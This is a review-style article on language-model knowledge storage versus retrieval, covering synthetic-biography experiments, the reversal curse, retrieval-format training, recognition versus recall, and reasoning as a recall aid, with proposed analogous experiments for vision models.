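A fair test would need facts that appearance doesn't reveal. Researchers could assign several thousand faces random attributes for multiple relations, then train a ViT on several photographs of each face, with an extra token that specifies the relation. Linear readouts at every layer would show where the attributes become available. To test for selection, researchers could calculate the intermediate vector for a person with different attributes and insert it into the network. If the unchanged later layers then produced the new attributes, they would be selecting facts that earlier layers had already retrieved. Retraining the early layers on new facts would be less informative, since they might adapt to almost anything the later layers do.

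## Training experiments on facts that are stored but not retrieved

When a commercial model gives a wrong answer, outsiders usually can't tell whether it lacks the fact or fails to retrieve it, because they don't know what its training data contained. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing facts, controlling how a model is trained on them, and asking for them in different ways.

### Biographies that a model can recite but not use

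Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They wrote a six-sentence biography of each person and trained a small language model from scratch on the biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half. The fine-tuning taught the model the question format without including any of the test answers.

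In the basic version, each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order. The model learned these texts almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Varying the biographies improved this result, while using a larger model and training for 1,350 passes through the data did not.

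| Training data | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography per person, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One biography per person, random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five differently worded biographies, fixed order | 41% |
| Five differently worded biographies, random order | 96.6% |
| One biography per person, mixed with questions about half of the people | 86.6% |

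To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the attributes from the model's final layer as it processed a biography. With one biography per person, the classifier for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. With five varied biographies, the classifiers could read all six attributes almost perfectly before the text mentioned any of them.

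The first model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the name together with the birth date, city, university and subject that preceded it, not from the name alone. It answered best, at 33%, on the birth date, which came straight after the name in every biography. So the model had stored the employer, but retrieving it required details that ordinary questions don't include. The model might still retrieve the employer by reciting the biography from the beginning.

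Training on varied biographies of some people also improved the model's answers about others who had only one biography each. Part of what the model learned from the variety was therefore a general tendency to attach attributes to names. Encoder models similar to BERT mostly failed to answer these questions even after training on varied biographies, except when the attribute was a single word or several independent words.

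### The reversal curse

A model can also fail to retrieve a learned fact when the question reverses the order used in training. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Given a description like this one, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time. If training had put the name before the description, accuracy on the same kind of question was close to zero, and the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

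Training on thirty paraphrases of each fact did not help the models reverse it, nor did a larger dataset, other model sizes or extra facts written in both orders. The models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so they had the necessary logic.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, and it did so 79% of the time. Given the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the training data mentioned each pair in each order.

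#### Missing or unreachable

The reversed fact may not be stored at all. In an associative memory, storing a fact adds the matrix $u e^{\top}$, which turns the subject's vector $e$ into the answer's vector $u$. Going back from $u$ to $e` would need a different matrix, $e u^{\top}$, which forward training doesn't add. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified Transformer, showing that after training in one direction, the block of weights needed for the other direction is zero.

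Experiments with other kinds of training support the same conclusion. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversed task for GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, and 0% for Llama, which only predicts the next word. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues reduced the problem by also training on text with the word order reversed and the names left intact. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders made accuracy in the two directions nearly equal.

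None of these remedies shows that the model forms a single concept of the fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that reversal works only if training makes the model predict the entity it will later have to name. Their measurements of the model's internal vectors suggest that it stores the two directions of the fact separately.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, that models store the association in both directions and fail only to recall it. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and most did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones. GPT-5, for example, could answer direct questions about 82.9% of the facts it had stored and reversed questions about 74%. But when the questions were multiple-choice, the reversed ones were no harder for any of the models.

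A multiple-choice question, however, lets the model work from the options. If one option for "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" is Oasis, the model can retrieve the venue from Oasis using only the forward link. Wikipedia facts also appear elsewhere on the web, often in both orders. The results for the invented celebrities are better evidence about facts that a model has seen in only one order, and they suggest that the reverse link is missing.

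### Learning how to retrieve before learning the fact

The experiments with biographies and celebrities used the same texts to teach both facts and ways of asking for them. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* separates the two by training in two stages. Most of its experiments use Pythia-410M, a small pre-trained language model, and invented countries with invented capitals.

The first stage trained one copy of the model on 1,000 facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." It trained another copy on the same facts in five forms: a statement, a label followed by a colon, a question, a dialogue and a command. The second stage trained both copies identically on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements. Any difference in how well they retrieve the new facts must therefore come from the first stage, which didn't include those facts. The table shows how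 often each copy generated the right capital for 300 of the new facts.

| Request | After statements only | After five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "X capital:" | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| "The city that is the capital of X is" | 89.5% | 80.1% |

Both copies had learned the facts equally well by every measure the researchers tried. Training the first copy four times as long on the new facts left its score on the list form, "- Capital of X:", at zero. Practice with the form of request helped, even on different content. The list form succeeded 90.0% of the time after a first stage with currencies instead of capitals, and 63.9% after a first stage with the wrong capital for every country.

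The paper's title is broader than these results support, because the skill transfers little to forms unlike the practised ones. The list form differs from one of the five practised forms, "Capital of A: B.", only by a dash at the start. The two forms that share no pair of neighbouring tokens with anything in the first stage, "X's capital is" and "X capital:", improved only a little.

The last few words before the answer seem to matter most. Replacing the final colon in the list form with "is" raised the first copy's score from zero to 94.8%, while adding 30 unrelated tokens before the request made almost no difference.

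#### The proposed cause

The researchers attribute the failure to the vector at the last token before the answer, which they call the context state. In their patching experiments, inserting this vector from a successful request into a failed one made the failed request succeed. Conversely, replacing the vector in the statement "The capital of X is" with the one from the list form reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%.

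Much of the effect comes from a single direction. The researchers subtracted the average vector for "The value of X:" from the average vector for "The value of X is", so the difference contained nothing about capitals. Adding this difference to the list form, which had been failing, raised accuracy from zero to 92.1%.

These swaps show what the vector does after training. To test its role during learning, the researchers trained the statement-only copy on the usual statements while shifting its context state towards that of other request forms, then removed the shift at test time. The table gives accuracy on "The capital of X:", a form they had not used to calculate the shift.

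| Model | No shift | Random shift | Targeted shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 2.4% | 10.0% | 94.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 26.6% | 33.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.2% | 72.2% | 99.3% |

The training text was the same in all three conditions, so the model's state while learning a fact affected how it could retrieve the fact later. In Qwen, a random shift also produced nearly half of the gain, which suggests that some of the benefit comes just from learning the fact under more varied conditions, similar to the benefit of varied biographies.

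The problem may be much smaller in large models that have already seen every common way of asking. Qwen answered 60.3% of list requests without any practice in the first stage. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference, in any of their 13 models, between questions worded like the source text and more natural ones.

### Recognising a fact and stating it

A model may fail to produce a fact but still recognise it as true. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) measured this gap during training. The researchers invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and fine-tuned eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each fact. After every pass through the data, they asked each model to state the answer and to judge correct and incorrect candidate answers.

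All eight models learned to judge the candidates before they could state the answers. More training usually closed the gap, though never completely in the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss fell steadily throughout, so a developer watching only the loss wouldn't notice the gap. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognize them declined more slowly and levelled off.

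They also replaced the original answers with new ones and continued training. The models then stated only the new answers but accepted both the old and new ones as correct. Edited language models can also return to an old answer when the prompt changes. In both cases, a correct new answer doesn't show that training has removed the old one.

But recognition is an easier test, and guessing inflates accuracy on it. For basketball results from around 2013, GPT-5.4 stated the correct final score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones, an average of 84%. A model that could state half the scores and guessed "yes" or "no" for the rest would average 75%. The remaining nine points are consistent with some knowledge that GPT-5.4 can't state, but they are much less than the full 34-point difference between 50% and 84%. Remembering vaguely that one team won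 easily would also be enough to reject many wrong scores.

### Written reasoning as an aid to recall

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This is useful for questions that require looking up several facts in sequence, because a single pass through the network has only a limited number of layers for those lookups. It is less obvious why reasoning should help with a question that needs only one fact, such as "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?"

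In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the weights. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, and sampled up to 100 answers per question. Reasoning raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled it in some cases.

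More attempts also produce more lucky guesses, especially when the answer is a year, so success within 100 attempts is weak evidence that a model has stored a particular fact. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing relations from EntityQuestions with many possible answers.

#### Separating recall from reasoning

About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, and reasoning did not help more on the more complex ones. This suggests that reasoning does not help mainly by breaking questions into steps, although the comparison is imprecise because there were few complex questions.

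The researchers then tested two other explanations on Gemini-2.5-Flash. The first is that writing any text gives the model more computation before it answers. To test this, they replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length mattered, not just the switch to reasoning mode. Beyond a certain length, more filler reduced accuracy.

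The other explanation is that related facts prompt the model to recall the answer. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's own reasoning, removed any that gave the answer, and supplied the rest as a list with reasoning switched off. The list helped much more than meaningless text of similar length, and on EntityQuestions it did as well as the full reasoning.

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that recalled facts account for most of the benefit. That may be true over many attempts, but filler does surprisingly well on the first. Ordinary reasoning scored 27.9% and 56.9% on the two question sets in a related test. If those scores are comparable with the filler scores, filler provides roughly three-quarters or more of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy.

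On the question about Nepal, the model named the wrong king without reasoning, but named the right one when given a list of the earlier kings from its own reasoning. This closely resembles reciting a biography to reach the employer. The model may have learned the kings as a sequence, so that the earlier names restore the cue for the next one.

The facts a model recalls while reasoning can also be false and lead to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the reasoning texts with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Harder questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

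#### How much stored knowledge reasoning recovers

Calderon and colleagues tried to measure how many of the extra facts a model recalls with reasoning were already stored in it. They counted a fact as stored if the model, without reasoning, could complete it from the preceding Wikipedia text, which averages a little over 100 words. They counted it as known only if the model could answer all four of their questions about it, two direct and two reversed.

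By these definitions, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. In models built for reasoning, turning reasoning on recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and only 5% to 20% of those that were not stored. This difference is larger than we would expect if reasoning mostly helped models to guess or deduce answers.

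Facts from rarely visited pages were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of these facts and 99.5% of facts from popular pages. Of the facts it stored, it could recall only 63.3% of those from rarely visited pages, compared with 84.6% of those from popular pages.

The definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall. They count a fact as stored if the model completes it correctly once, but as known only if the model answers every question about it correctly, including reversed ones. If models store the two directions of a fact separately, some of these recall failures occur because the model never stored the reversed direction. But GPT-5 also failed to answer direct questions about 17% of the facts it had stored, so reversal can't explain all of the gap.

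Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, found that more reasoning hardly changed how often models stated facts correctly. They compared levels of reasoning effort instead of turning reasoning on and off, and their facts included share prices and lottery numbers, which have few related facts that could serve as cues.

### What training experiments add to studies of internals

If a model trained on an invented fact can state it in response to one request, the fact must be in the weights, even if another request fails. This is stronger evidence of storage than a neuron's score or a successful edit, because the answer can't have come from anywhere else. But it doesn't show which layers or weights hold the fact. Allen-Zhu and Li's classifiers show at which word an attribute becomes readable, but only from the final layer.

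The experiments suggest that recall can fail at two places in the staged account. Recall from the single biographies failed at the subject, because the person's name did not bring up the employer. For the list requests, recall failed at the last token, where a replacement vector was enough to restore most of the capitals.

This matters for tracing studies because they usually start with prompts that the model answers correctly, so they map only the retrieval routes that work. If switching off a component stops the model from answering, the fact may still be stored, with only one route to it blocked. Before concluding that the fact is gone, a researcher would need to ask for it in several ways and also let the model reason in writing.

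### Comparable experiments for vision models

The vision studies that controlled training most carefully, such as those by Meehan et al. and Wang et al., tested memory for single images. Other results only suggest that vision models have knowledge they can't use. Misclassified images often contain patches for which the right class ranks first, and vision–language models often answer a question about a named person correctly but fail when given the person's picture instead. The researchers didn't control what the model had learned about the class or the person in either case.

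Finding classes that an image encoder separates but its attached language model can't name doesn't show that the model has stored the names. Suppose a classifier trained on the encoder's output distinguishes two species of warbler perfectly, while the full model outputs "bird" for both. The encoder has learned the visual difference, but the classifier got the names from its training labels. The language model may never have learned the names, or it may have learned them from text without linking them to these birds.

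Invented objects or faces with invented names would remove this ambiguity. An experiment like the one with biographies could train a model on either one photograph of each person or five with different poses and backgrounds, always captioned with the person's name. Researchers would then fine-tune the model on questions about half of the people and test it on new photographs of the other half. If a model trained on one photograph per person fails, it may have linked the name to the background or the shirt, much as the biography model linked the employer to the preceding sentences. Testing it on the original photograph would show whether it stored the name at all.

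A two-stage version could separate learning a name from learning to produce it. One model would first be trained on captions, questions, lists and yes-or-no judgements about one group of faces, while another would be trained only on captions of the same faces. Both would then learn a second group from captions alone. If only the first model could name the new faces when asked, the other would have failed at retrieval. Freezing the image encoder in the second stage would help show whether the names had to be learned in the language model or in the layers connecting it to the encoder.

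A test of reversal would need a model that can both name a face and draw or select a face from a name. CLIP would be a poor choice because it is trained to match images with captions by similarity, which is the same in both directions. A model trained only to caption pictures would be a better choice. Yes-or-no questions such as "Is this Anya Forger?" would need wrong names that are just as familiar to the model, because it could otherwise reject them without using the face.

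Some vision–language models answer questions about a person more accurately if they first name the person in the picture. Replacing the name with filler of the same length would show whether the name helps or the model only needs more computation. The language model could still supply every fact except the link between the face and the name. Testing whether the image encoder itself stores facts would require training it on attributes that neither the picture nor the language model's training text reveals.
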